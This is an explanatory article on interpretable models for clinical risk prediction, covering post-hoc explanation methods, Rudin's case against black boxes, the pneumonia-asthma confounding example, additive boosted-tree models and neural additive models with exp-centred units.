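# Intrinsically interpretable neural networks: additive, monotone and prototype-based designs and their tests on clinical data

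## Reading a network directly instead of explaining it afterwards

Designers of an intrinsically interpretable neural network restrict its structure so that the parts a person inspects are the same parts that compute the prediction. Most neural networks lack this restriction and are black boxes, meaning that their path from inputs to prediction is too complex for a person to follow. People who want to understand a black box usually run a separate method on the finished model to produce a post-hoc explanation. Medicine is an obvious place to try the restricted designs because hospitals hold a lot of structured clinical data (patient information in named fields, such as laboratory values and diagnoses), and a doctor may well want to know why a model puts one patient at higher risk than another.

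### A model that anyone can read, and why it is too stiff

Logistic regression is the standard readable model for a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each predictor (an input variable, such as age) by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. The total is the log-odds of the outcome, which is the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the outcome's probability.

Take an invented model of the risk of dying within 30 days of admission. It starts at −3.0 for a 60-year-old without heart failure whose systolic blood pressure is 120. It adds 0.05 for each year of age above 60 and 0.9 for heart failure, and it subtracts 0.02 for each unit of blood pressure above 120. A 70-year-old with heart failure and a pressure of 140 gets

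−3.0 + 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.4 = −2.0

and the probability is 1/(1 + e^2.0), or about 12%. Nothing is hidden here. Heart failure counts for more than ten extra years of age, and without it the same patient would have a total of −2.9 and a risk of about 5%.

The same change in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts, depending on the starting point. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) reproduces a points score for the risk of rearrest after prison in which each point is worth one unit of log-odds. The risks for scores from −1 to 4 are 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0%, 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3%. One point adds 23 percentage points in the middle of the scale and 7 at the top.

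The model is limited because each coefficient is a straight slope. If the invented patient's pressure were 190, the model would subtract 1.4 instead of 0.4, lowering the predicted risk to 5%. If very high pressure is dangerous, the true relation is U-shaped, and a single slope cannot fit it. The model also adds 0.9 for heart failure at every age, even if heart failure is more dangerous for older patients. An analyst can add a squared term or a product of two predictors by hand, but has to guess beforehand which ones are needed.

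A neural network with enough units can approximate U-shapes and interactions (joint effects of two or more predictors that no sum of separate effects can reproduce) without anyone specifying them. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function, and the next layer does the same with the outputs of the first. But blood pressure feeds every unit in the first layer, where it mixes with age and heart failure, and every later layer mixes those outputs again. A network with three predictors and two layers of 64 units has 4,481 adjustable numbers, and none of them is the effect of blood pressure. That effect differs between patients, depending on their other predictors.

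### Explanations made after training

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced partial dependence, a simple way to plot how a black-box model's predictions change with one predictor. To plot the curve for blood pressure, one sets it to 100 for every patient in the data, leaves their other values unchanged, and averages the model's predictions, then repeats this at 110, 120 and so on. Friedman showed that the curve completely describes a predictor's effect when the model combines that predictor with the others by simple addition or multiplication. For other models, he claimed only that the curve can give "helpful clues".

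*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) shows with a simulation how badly the clues can mislead. In its 1,000 generated cases, the outcome rose with one predictor at a slope of 5 when a second predictor was positive, and fell at the same slope when the second was negative. Boosted decision trees fitted to these cases gave a nearly flat partial dependence curve, as if the first predictor hardly mattered, because the two halves of the data cancelled. The averages can also draw on combinations of values far outside the training data, as Apley (2016) points out in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*. For example, setting age to 20 for every patient creates 20-year-olds with dementia, and the model's output for them may be close to arbitrary.

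LIME explains one prediction at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate many altered copies of a case, run the black box on each, and fit a small linear model to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of the small model are the explanation. They wrote that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model, and that a good fit near one patient implies nothing about the model as a whole. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that the fitting itself also involves sources of uncertainty that users should take into account.

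SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides a prediction among the predictors using a rule from game theory. Suppose the average predicted risk is 5% and a certain patient's is 12%. Age alone would move the expected prediction to 8%, and heart failure alone would move it to 7%. If age comes first, it gets 3 percentage points and heart failure gets the remaining 4. If heart failure comes first, it gets 2 and age gets 5. SHAP averages over the two orders, so age receives 4 points and heart failure 3, which together account for the 7-point difference. Exact computation is hard with many predictors, and the practical versions often assume that the predictors are independent, which is rarely true in patient records. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". For a linear model with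 independent predictors, for example, SHAP returns each coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the average, which a reader could calculate directly from the model.

These methods often explain the same prediction differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work, and 21 of them had often encountered disagreements. The team then applied six methods to a neural network with seven predictors, trained on data from COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to rate a defendant's risk of reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the predictors were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that predictors ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. In a follow-up study, 86% of responses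 showed that practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because a LIME coefficient is a local slope and a SHAP value is a share of a difference. Of the 25 data scientists, 24 said the two numbers are not directly comparable. But a doctor who asks which predictors drove a prediction wants one answer. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, have since proposed scoring an explanation by how well it rebuilds the model's predictions.

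### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, concludes that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Her main premise is that a readable model need not predict worse, at least for structured data with meaningful predictors. She calls the opposite assumption, which leads many people to accept black boxes, a myth. On such data, she says, logistic regression or a short list of rules often does about as well as a deep network once the data are properly prepared. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from reading the results, finding faults in the data and trying again. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest whose rules asked for a black box plus an explanation, she reports no difference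 in performance between the interpretable models and the explained black boxes.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect this more widely. Many different models can usually predict almost equally well on a finite dataset, and she calls these near-best models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model simple enough to read. This argument makes her claim plausible but doesn't prove it for any particular dataset, and she grants that finding the readable model can be computationally hard.

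Rudin next argues that explanations of black boxes are unfaithful. A perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, making that model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and the user may not know which those are. Even an explanation that agrees closely may calculate its predictions differently. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so an approximation can depend on race even when the original model does not. SHAP's contributions add up to the prediction by construction, which avoids the problem of mismatched predictions. They still don't show how the model calculated the prediction, because very different functions can produce the same total.

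Explanations may also leave out too much. Rudin's example is a heat map over a photograph of a husky, which looks essentially the same whether it explains the label "Siberian husky" or the label "transverse flute". The map shows which parts of the image the network relies on, but not how it uses them. A list that only names the important predictors has the same defect.

Two further premises are about people. The first is that users often have information the model lacks and need to know how to combine the two. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. The second is that complicated models make clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, so if typists err on 1% of them, more than half of all forms contain an error. This is an objection to any model with many inputs, whether or not it is interpretable.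 COMPAS is also an imperfect substitute for a neural network, because experts designed it by hand and, as Rudin notes, it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.

She therefore suggests a possible rule that no one should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A milder version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

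### The call for interpretable networks

Much of Rudin's paper is about rule lists and points scores. In *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* (2023; published as a viewpoint in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2025), Swamy, Frej and Käser share her complaint about explanations but do not want to go back to traditional models. They expect the field to keep preferring large neural networks for their capabilities and ease of use, so they call for networks that are interpretable in themselves.

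They want an explanation to arrive within seconds, reflect the model accurately or at least carry a level of confidence, suggest something to do, make sense to people who are not computer scientists, and stay consistent across similar cases. They argue that post-hoc methods fall short on all five, because some take tens of minutes, most give no measure of confidence, and several produce explanations that change with the random seed. The speed complaint looks overstated for patient records. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, and needed about ten minutes only for a large image network.

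InterpretCC, one of the designs proposed by Swamy and colleagues, has a first network choose a few predictors, or groups of predictors, for each case and pass only those to smaller specialist networks. The reader then knows for certain which predictors the prediction used. How a specialist network uses them remains opaque, so the model is only partly readable. Swamy and colleagues also concede that interpretable designs require work from developers and may lower accuracy. They disagree with Rudin less than they suggest, since she too describes neural networks with readable parts and thinks they can match black boxes on images.

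### Whether accuracy is enough

Philosophers of medicine have answered that doctors often do without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Persuasive explanations can also be wrong. Surgeons kept performing radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials showed it was false. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes the resulting position, reliabilism, as an argument from consistency, which holds that a model should be judged by the same standards of evidence as any other medical intervention. On this view, if a black box misses fewer sick patients than a readable model, choosing the readable one harms people. Readable models also carry a risk, because doctors who see predicted risk fall as blood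 pressure rises may think that raising blood pressure would help.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants explanations regardless of how much accuracy is lost. It is weaker against Rudin, who denies that interpretable models lose much accuracy on structured data. Validation also supports only the use that was tested, and a readable model can reveal a mismatch between that use and the doctor's question, as when pneumonia models learned to link asthma with a lower risk of death. A slightly less accurate model may also help patients more if doctors use it better. Both the accuracy lost to a constraint and the model's performance where it will be used have to be measured.

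### Measuring a risk model

AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. Suppose two patients died, with predicted risks of 30% and 10%, and three survived, with predicted risks of 20%, 15% and 5%. The model correctly ranks four of the six pairs of a patient who died and one who survived, so its AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

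Average precision is calculated by going down the ranked list from the top, recording at each death the share of patients so far who died, and averaging those shares. Here the deaths rank first and fourth, so the shares are 1/1 and 2/4 and the average is 0.75. Average precision can be much lower than AUROC when the outcome is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,010 patients die, and all ten rank directly below 50 survivors at the top of the list. The AUROC is 0.95, but the average precision is about 0.10, because a doctor working down the list would meet 50 false alarms before the first death.

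A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed rates. For example, about 12 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 12% should have the outcome. AUROC and average precision do not measure calibration. Doubling every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model would leave both unchanged but make the model badly calibrated.

External validation means testing the finished model on patients from institutions that did not supply its training data. A model trained at one hospital may depend on that hospital's practices, and testing it on other patients from the same hospital will not reveal this. Rudin mentions a chest X-ray network that picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of X-ray machine rather than the patient's condition.

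### Three constraints

Rudin's working definition of an interpretable model is a model whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects known facts about the subject. Researchers have tried many such constraints on neural networks, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts the resulting networks into five families. Three constraints are especially relevant to predicting risk from patient records.

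An additive network computes a separate function of each predictor and adds the results, so a reader can view each predictor's effect as a curve. A monotone network never lowers its prediction (or never raises it) when a chosen predictor increases and the others stay fixed, so a reader knows the direction of that predictor's effect but not its size. A prototype network compares a new case with learned reference examples and predicts from the similarities, so a reader can see which examples the case resembles.

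In an additive network, the blood-pressure curve could turn upwards again at the high end, where the invented patient's pressure of 190 lies. Forcing the network to be monotone in blood pressure would prevent this, which is one reason to impose a direction only where doctors already know it.

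## The pneumonia risk models: what a readable additive model revealed

The link between asthma and a lower risk of death came out of a 1990s project, based at the University of Pittsburgh, to identify pneumonia patients who would be safe at home. Doctors and computer scientists trained several kinds of model to predict which patients would die. A neural network was among the most accurate, but they decided against using it on patients. Twenty years later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explained that decision in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* and fitted a readable additive model to the same records.

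### The models of the 1990s

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight models on 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals. About 11% of them died. The models could use 46 predictors, including age, asthma and blood pressure. The team trained them on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Because the aim was to find candidates for home treatment, the team used each model to select the patients with the highest predicted chance of survival, then counted how many of those died. When about 30% of patients were selected, fewer than 1.5% of those selected died. When between 10% and 60% were selected, the death rates for all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. Caruana and colleagues reported that the neural network's AUROC on these patients was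 about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's.

One of the eight was a set of if-then rules, which Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) had described in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. One rule put patients under 23 with enough oxygen in their blood at low risk, and another put anyone with a systolic blood pressure below 60 at high risk. A doctor can read such a rule and delete it if it looks wrong. Reading a whole set takes longer, because those in the 1997 comparison had between 90 and 427 rules.

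Caruana and colleagues also mention a much wider gap on a second dataset, where the neural network had an AUROC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. The figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which studied 2,287 patients from five institutions in the United States and Canada. A "dire outcome" meant death, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for problems such as respiratory failure, and 57% of the patients in the test set who had one survived. The best model averaged ten neural networks with 15,104 weights each. The team also trained these networks to predict related quantities, such as the length of the hospital stay, because a long stay is a sign of severe illness even in a patient who recovers.

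The gap between logistic regression and the neural networks is a poor measure of how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Logistic regression scored 0.774 when trained on all 1,601 training patients but 0.829 when trained on only 800 of them, and Cooper and colleagues suspected that their method of choosing its predictors was the cause. The networks scored 0.863, the rules 0.851, and a simple Bayes model 0.854. The simple Bayes model treats the predictors as independent of each other once the outcome is known. It is also additive, since its log-odds are a sum of one contribution per predictor. Neither the rules nor the simple Bayes model differed significantly from the networks in a test set of 686 patients.

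At one threshold, the networks recommended home treatment for 394 of the test patients, five of whom had a dire outcome. Doctors had treated 280 at home, and five of those also had a dire outcome. Cooper and colleagues estimated that following the model in American emergency departments could save about $1.5 billion a year. But doctors had kept 132 of the 394 in hospital, and the estimate assumes that these patients would have done equally well at home.

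### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

On one of the pneumonia datasets, the rule-based system learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The 1995 and 1997 papers do not report this rule, which comes from a later account by Caruana, who had worked on the project. According to him, the pattern in the data was real. Doctors usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how much more care these patients received, but the explanation is plausible.

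Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of asthma patients die when treated in intensive care, but 25% would die at home. Among other patients, 10% die on an ordinary ward and 12% would die at home. The hospital's records contain only the 5% and the 10%, so an accurate model would rate asthma patients as lower-risk. If doctors then used the model to decide whom to send home, they would start with the asthma patients, and the death rate in that group would rise from 5% to 25%.

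The model estimates

P(death | predictors), under the treatment that doctors chose,

while the decision depends on

P(death | predictors), if the patient goes home.

The two differ when doctors choose the treatment partly because of a predictor and the treatment changes the outcome, which is called confounding by treatment. Cooper and colleagues knew in 1997 that their data covered only hospital patients. They stated that they had to assume a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption does not hold for asthma patients. A randomised trial comparing home and hospital care would avoid the problem, but the team considered it unethical because some severely ill patients would be assigned to home care.

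Testing on held-out data cannot reveal the error either, because the test patients with asthma received the same intensive care as those in the training set. A model that rates them as low-risk will therefore get a higher AUROC.

The team assumed that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have removed asthma from the predictors or retrained the network without asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they did not know what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive more aggressive care and therefore look safe to send home. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but its asthma coefficient was visible, and anyone could change it from negative to zero or positive. The team went ahead with logistic regression.

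### The additive model of 2015

Caruana and colleagues wanted a model that was as easy to correct as logistic regression but more accurate. They went back to the 14,199 hospital patients and used the same division into training and test sets. Their model has the form

log-odds = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

where β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a shape function, a curve that gives one predictor's contribution at each of its values. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Each fⱼₖ gives the joint contribution of two predictors, and a reader can view it as a heat map. The algorithm first fits the single-predictor curves and then ranks the possible pairs by how much they explain of what is left over. The 46 predictors form 1,035 pairs, of which the final model uses 10, making 56 terms in all.

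The curves came from boosted decision trees, not from neural networks. A small tree might split patients at age 67 and give one value to those below and another to those above. Boosting adds many such trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Since each tree uses only one predictor or one pair, the trees that use only age add up to a single stepped curve. The team repeated the fitting on 100 random resamples of the patients and used the spread of the results to draw error bars. Such models are now usually called explainable boosting machines (EBMs). Neural additive models keep the sum but replace the trees with small neural networks.

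The second task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The data came from one large hospital, with 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 for training and 100,823 from 2013 for testing. There were 3,956 predictors, including laboratory results and summaries of doctors' notes, and 8.9% of the patients returned. The AUROCs on both tasks were:

| Model | Pneumonia death | 30-day readmission |
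|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single predictors only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosting without the additive limit) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs came first for pneumonia and nearly tied for first on readmission. Most of its lead over logistic regression came from the curves, and the pairs added less than 0.004 on either task. For pneumonia, the logistic regression used ranges that medical experts had set by hand, such as ages 40 to 54. When the team gave the additive model the same ranges, it lost about 0.01, most of its lead.

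The comparison does not include a neural network. According to the abstract of a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the additive model was as accurate as the best networks the team had trained on the pneumonia data years before. Those networks were small by later standards (the one in the 1997 comparison had eight hidden units). The results also do not include calibration, and neither test was an external validation.

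### Reading the curves and editing them

The age curve for pneumonia is flat at about −0.27 up to the age of 50, crosses zero around 70 and reaches about +0.35 at 86. For a patient whose other terms cancel out, this rise increases the predicted risk of death from about 8% to about 14%. The curve jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in activity or health insurance. They suggest that the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or may be an artefact. When they fitted the model with splines, which are smooth curves, it missed such details and was about as accurate as logistic regression. Different ways of fitting an additive model can produce quite different curves at similar accuracy, so a small bump is weak evidence of a real effect.

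The heart-rate curve revealed a fault in the data. It showed no difference in risk between rates of 40 and 120, and the team found that no patients had a recorded rate in that range. The database recorded zero whenever a value was normal or missing, as it was for 91% of patients. A neural network trained on these records would also have used the zeros, and its users might never have noticed.

The asthma term was easy to find, and it lowered the predicted risk, as in the 1990s. The model also predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, that these patients get earlier and more aggressive care. The original team had not recognised either pattern, even though some of its models were readable. Someone still has to examine each term and notice that it looks suspicious, which is harder when a misleading pattern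 matches what doctors expect.

An analyst can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Every curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average score unchanged. But deletion only gives an asthma patient the same score as an otherwise identical patient without asthma, which may still be far too low. Somebody has to choose the right value from medical knowledge, because the hospital records do not show what happens to asthma patients at home. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are also predictors, and their terms may still contain part of the same pattern after the asthma term is deleted. The edited model would probably have a slightly lower AUROC on the test patients, but it would be safer to use for admissions.

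Whether the asthma term needs editing depends on the model's purpose. A hospital that wants to predict deaths under its current care should keep it, since asthma patients who go to intensive care do die less often. The additive curve shows exactly how the model uses asthma, apart from any pair terms that include it, but not what would happen if a patient's treatment or asthma status changed. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves causally, and add that some of them would change if the model were retrained with other predictors.

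Post-hoc methods could have found some of this. A partial dependence plot of the neural network would probably have shown a lower average risk for asthma patients, and an analyst could have made one for each of the 46 predictors. But Goldstein and colleagues showed that averages can hide opposite effects in different groups. With the additive model, an analyst can check the whole model by inspecting its 56 terms.

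The readmission model has 4,456 terms, so such a complete check is hardly possible. Caruana and colleagues instead sorted the terms by their contribution for one patient at a time. One patient had a predicted readmission risk of 93%, and the four largest contributions came from the number of hospital stays ever and in the last 12, 6 and 3 months. These counts overlap, so the data give little basis for dividing the effect among them. For another high-risk patient, the top six terms were all drugs, several of them used in chemotherapy, and together they added 1.54 to the log-odds. The paper describes this as tripling the odds, but it multiplies them by e^1.54, or about 4.7.

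### Whether people read the curves correctly

Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, tested twelve doctors from the anaesthesiology and intensive care department of a German university hospital. They trained the same kind of boosted-tree model to predict death in hospital, using public records of patients' first 48 hours of intensive care at a Boston hospital. With 714 predictors, the model had an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.870 for the best neural network previously reported on the task. The version for the doctors used 34 predictors and had an AUROC of 0.850.

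After watching a ten-minute video, each doctor studied eight of the model's terms, four curves and four heat maps. The researchers had chosen half the terms because they contradicted medical knowledge. The doctors judged yes-or-no statements about each term, such as whether a breathing rate of 35 carries a lower risk than a rate of 30. They were right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their median confidence was "certain", the second-highest of seven levels. Complicated shapes, weak effects and outlying values made the terms harder to read.

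The doctors also had to decide whether each term should stay in the model, and they disagreed. This is a problem for editing by hand because the result depends on who does it. The researchers had expected low agreement, since the question leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The study had twelve volunteers from one department and no comparison with another kind of model. It shows that doctors can read most of the information in a curve, but it is weaker evidence that they would agree on what to correct.

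In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied whether two tools, SHAP and the additive models in the InterpretML software package, help people find common faults in data and models. They observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197, and found that even data scientists tended to trust both tools too much.

The largest of these studies, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), used a linear model, which is much simpler than a set of curves. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some participants saw the model's coefficients. The model used either two or eight predictors. People who saw the coefficients of the two-predictor model were best at guessing what it would predict.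 They did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-predictor black box, although most would have made better estimates by doing so.

The researchers also included apartments that the model badly overpriced. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The same happened in a second experiment with lower prices, but not in a third, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, the difference appeared again but disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. The researchers think the coefficients overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment.

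The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and doctors reading curves about patients may behave differently. The result is still evidence against assuming that a doctor who sees a model's workings during a consultation will catch its mistakes. It is weaker evidence against inspecting a model before anyone uses it, since Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves found the overpriced apartments by reading the coefficients, much as Caruana and colleagues found the asthma term. Hegselmann and colleagues also favour inspection before use, because doctors often lack the time to check an explanation for every patient but could check a readable model once.

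## The neural additive model: one small network for each predictor

*Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Frosst and colleagues, 2020) introduced the neural version of the additive design behind the 2015 pneumonia model. Caruana and Geoffrey Hinton were on the team. A neural additive model (NAM) gives each predictor its own small network and adds up the outputs.

William Potts had proposed a similar design, "generalized additive neural networks", in 1999, but an analyst had to study plots to decide when to add a hidden unit, and most predictors ended up with a network of just one. Agarwal and colleagues used far larger networks and trained them automatically. They favored networks over trees mainly for practical reasons, because networks run on standard deep-learning hardware and are easy to extend, for example to several outcomes at once. They did not claim a general gain in accuracy over trees.

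### From curve readings to a probability

A NAM has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

where E[y] is the expected outcome for a patient with predictors x₁ to x_K. For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is the probability p and g converts it to log-odds. For a quantity such as a house price, g leaves the value unchanged. Each f is a network with one input and one output. The standard version has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, which makes 6,401 adjustable numbers per predictor. Nobody has to read those numbers. Since only one value enters the network, an analyst can run it at every value in the predictor's range and plot the output, and the plot is then a complete description of that network.

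Take again the invented 70-year-old with heart failure, this time with a systolic blood pressure of 190. Suppose a NAM has an intercept of −2.6. Its age curve reads +0.3 at 70, its heart-failure network gives +0.7, and its blood-pressure curve, which is U-shaped, reads +0.6 at 190. The log-odds are

−2.6 + 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.6 = −1.0

and the probability is 1/(1 + e^1.0), or about 27%. If the curve reads −0.3 at a pressure of 140, the total there is −1.9 and the risk is 13%. The logistic regression, with its straight slope, gave the same patient only 5% at 190.

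All the networks train together. For each patient, the model adds up the networks' current outputs, computes the predicted risk of death p, and compares it with the outcome y, which is 1 for a death and 0 otherwise. The loss is −log p if the patient died and −log(1 − p) if not. Its derivative with respect to the log-odds is p − y, and because the log-odds are a sum, every network receives the same value. If the patient with a predicted risk of 27% dies, the value is −0.73, so training pushes up the age network's output at 70, the heart-failure network's output for "yes", and the pressure network's output at 190. Backpropagation then calculates how to change the weights inside each network. If heart-failure patients tend to be older, a heart-failure network trained by itself would also absorb some of the effect of age. In joint training, the age network accounts for part of the deaths among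 these patients.

### Centring the curves

Adding 1 to the whole age curve and subtracting 1 from the whole pressure curve would not change any prediction, but it would make age look dangerous at every value and pressure look harmless. Agarwal and colleagues remove this ambiguity by centring each curve, which means subtracting its average over the training patients and adding that average to the intercept.

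Suppose the heart-failure network gave 1.9 for "yes" and 1.0 for "no" before centring, and two patients in nine had heart failure. The average output is 1.2, so the centred outputs are +0.7 and −0.2, and the intercept rises from −3.8 to −2.6. The zero line therefore depends on who was in the training data. If half the patients had heart failure, the centred outputs would be +0.45 and −0.45, but the difference between them would still be 0.9. It is therefore safer to read differences from a centred plot than individual values.

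Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, point out that centring the curves only prevents constants from shifting between them. When predictors overlap, part of one curve's shape can also move into another with almost no effect on the predictions (concurvity), and flexible networks make this easier.

Agarwal and colleagues train up to 100 NAMs from different random starting weights to show how well the data determine each curve. They draw each version of a curve as a thin, semi-transparent line over pink bars, which are darker where there are more patients. Where the lines spread apart over pale bars, the model had little data to learn from.

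### Sharp jumps and the exp-centred unit

Risk can change abruptly at a certain value, for instance where doctors start a treatment. Ordinary neural networks are bad at learning such jumps. Most use ReLU units, which output zero until their weighted input becomes positive and then rise in a straight line. A network of these units produces a curve made of straight pieces. To fit a jump, one piece must be very steep, which requires large weights, but training starts from small ones.

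Agarwal and colleagues demonstrated the problem with artificial data. They took 100 evenly spaced inputs between −1 and 1, gave each a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and drew 100 yes-or-no labels at each input. After 10,000 passes through the data, a network with 1,024 ReLU units and another with three hidden layers each still produced a fairly smooth curve. Both networks were large enough to fit every point, and the problem disappeared when each training step used all the data instead of a small batch, so the problem comes from how the networks train.

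Their remedy is the exp-centred unit, or ExU, which computes

h(x) = φ(exp(w) · (x − b))

where w and b are learned and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. The slope is exp(w), so it is 1 when w is 0 and about 55 when w is 4. Small changes in w can thus make a curve very steep. The team starts w at around 3 or 4 and uses a φ that is zero below zero and stops rising at 1. With w at 4, the unit climbs from 0 to 1 over an input distance of 0.018 and is flat on both sides. If an analyst rescales ages 18 to 90 to run from −1 to 1, the whole climb takes about eight months of age. The cap lets the network add a jump in one place without tilting the rest of the curve.

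A network of 1,024 such units fitted the artificial data much better. But the probabilities in that data were random, so the network had memorised noise, and a risk model that did the same would be useless on new patients. ExU networks even start out as random jagged curves. The team therefore trains NAMs with a loss of the form

average of [prediction loss + λ₁ · (mean squared curve output)] + λ₂ · (size of the weights)

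The λ₁ term pulls each curve towards zero unless the data support a contribution, and the λ₂ term discourages large weights. The team also uses dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training. Each thinned-out network still produces a jagged curve, but their average is much smoother and can keep a few real jumps. The dropout rate was 20% on the intensive-care data described below and 80% on a dataset of credit-card fraud. A further option switches off a predictor's entire network at random to spread contributions across correlated predictors, but tuning set that rate to zero on the intensive-care data.

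Later papers disagree about whether ExU units are worth using. *Higher-order Neural Additive Models* (2022) argues that they often fail to learn when combined with ReLU, because exp(w) is always positive, so the unit outputs zero and gets no training signal for every negative input. The proof leaves out the shift b, which can move that dead region, so the objection is weaker than it first appears. Still, a unit learns nothing from patients whose values fall below its threshold. Zhang and colleagues write that follow-up work has found ordinary ReLU units better in practice.

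The most recent evidence favours ExU units, though on a different kind of problem. Helmersson, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models*, estimate how the effect of an exposure such as heat is spread over the following days. When they removed parts of their network one at a time, replacing the ExU input layer with an ordinary one increased the error most. Their design uses smooth functions instead of the capped ReLU, which may be why it benefits from steep slopes without the jaggedness.

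### Equal accuracy, different curves

The main clinical test of the NAM was to predict death among intensive-care patients in MIMIC-II, a public database. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) uses the same data and reports 24,508 patients, 17 predictors and a death rate of 12.25%.

Many of the NAM's curves matched medical knowledge. Predicted risk was lowest at heart rates of 60 to 80 and rose above 100. It fell steadily as scores on the Glasgow coma scale improved, although the model didn't require that curve to go in one direction. Patients with AIDS had a lower predicted risk than other intensive-care patients, which looks as odd as the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data. Doctors told the team that this was probably right, because AIDS is one of the less dangerous reasons for being in intensive care.

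The curve for the PF ratio, a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood, dropped suddenly at 332. The team traced the drop to missing values that had been filled in with the average, 332. Doctors had not measured the ratio in most patients, usually because their breathing seemed fine. The blood-pressure curve dipped just above 175, 200 and 225, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to treatments that doctors begin at those levels. This explanation is plausible, but they did not check it against treatment records. They had no explanation for a drop in risk at a bilirubin level of about 35.

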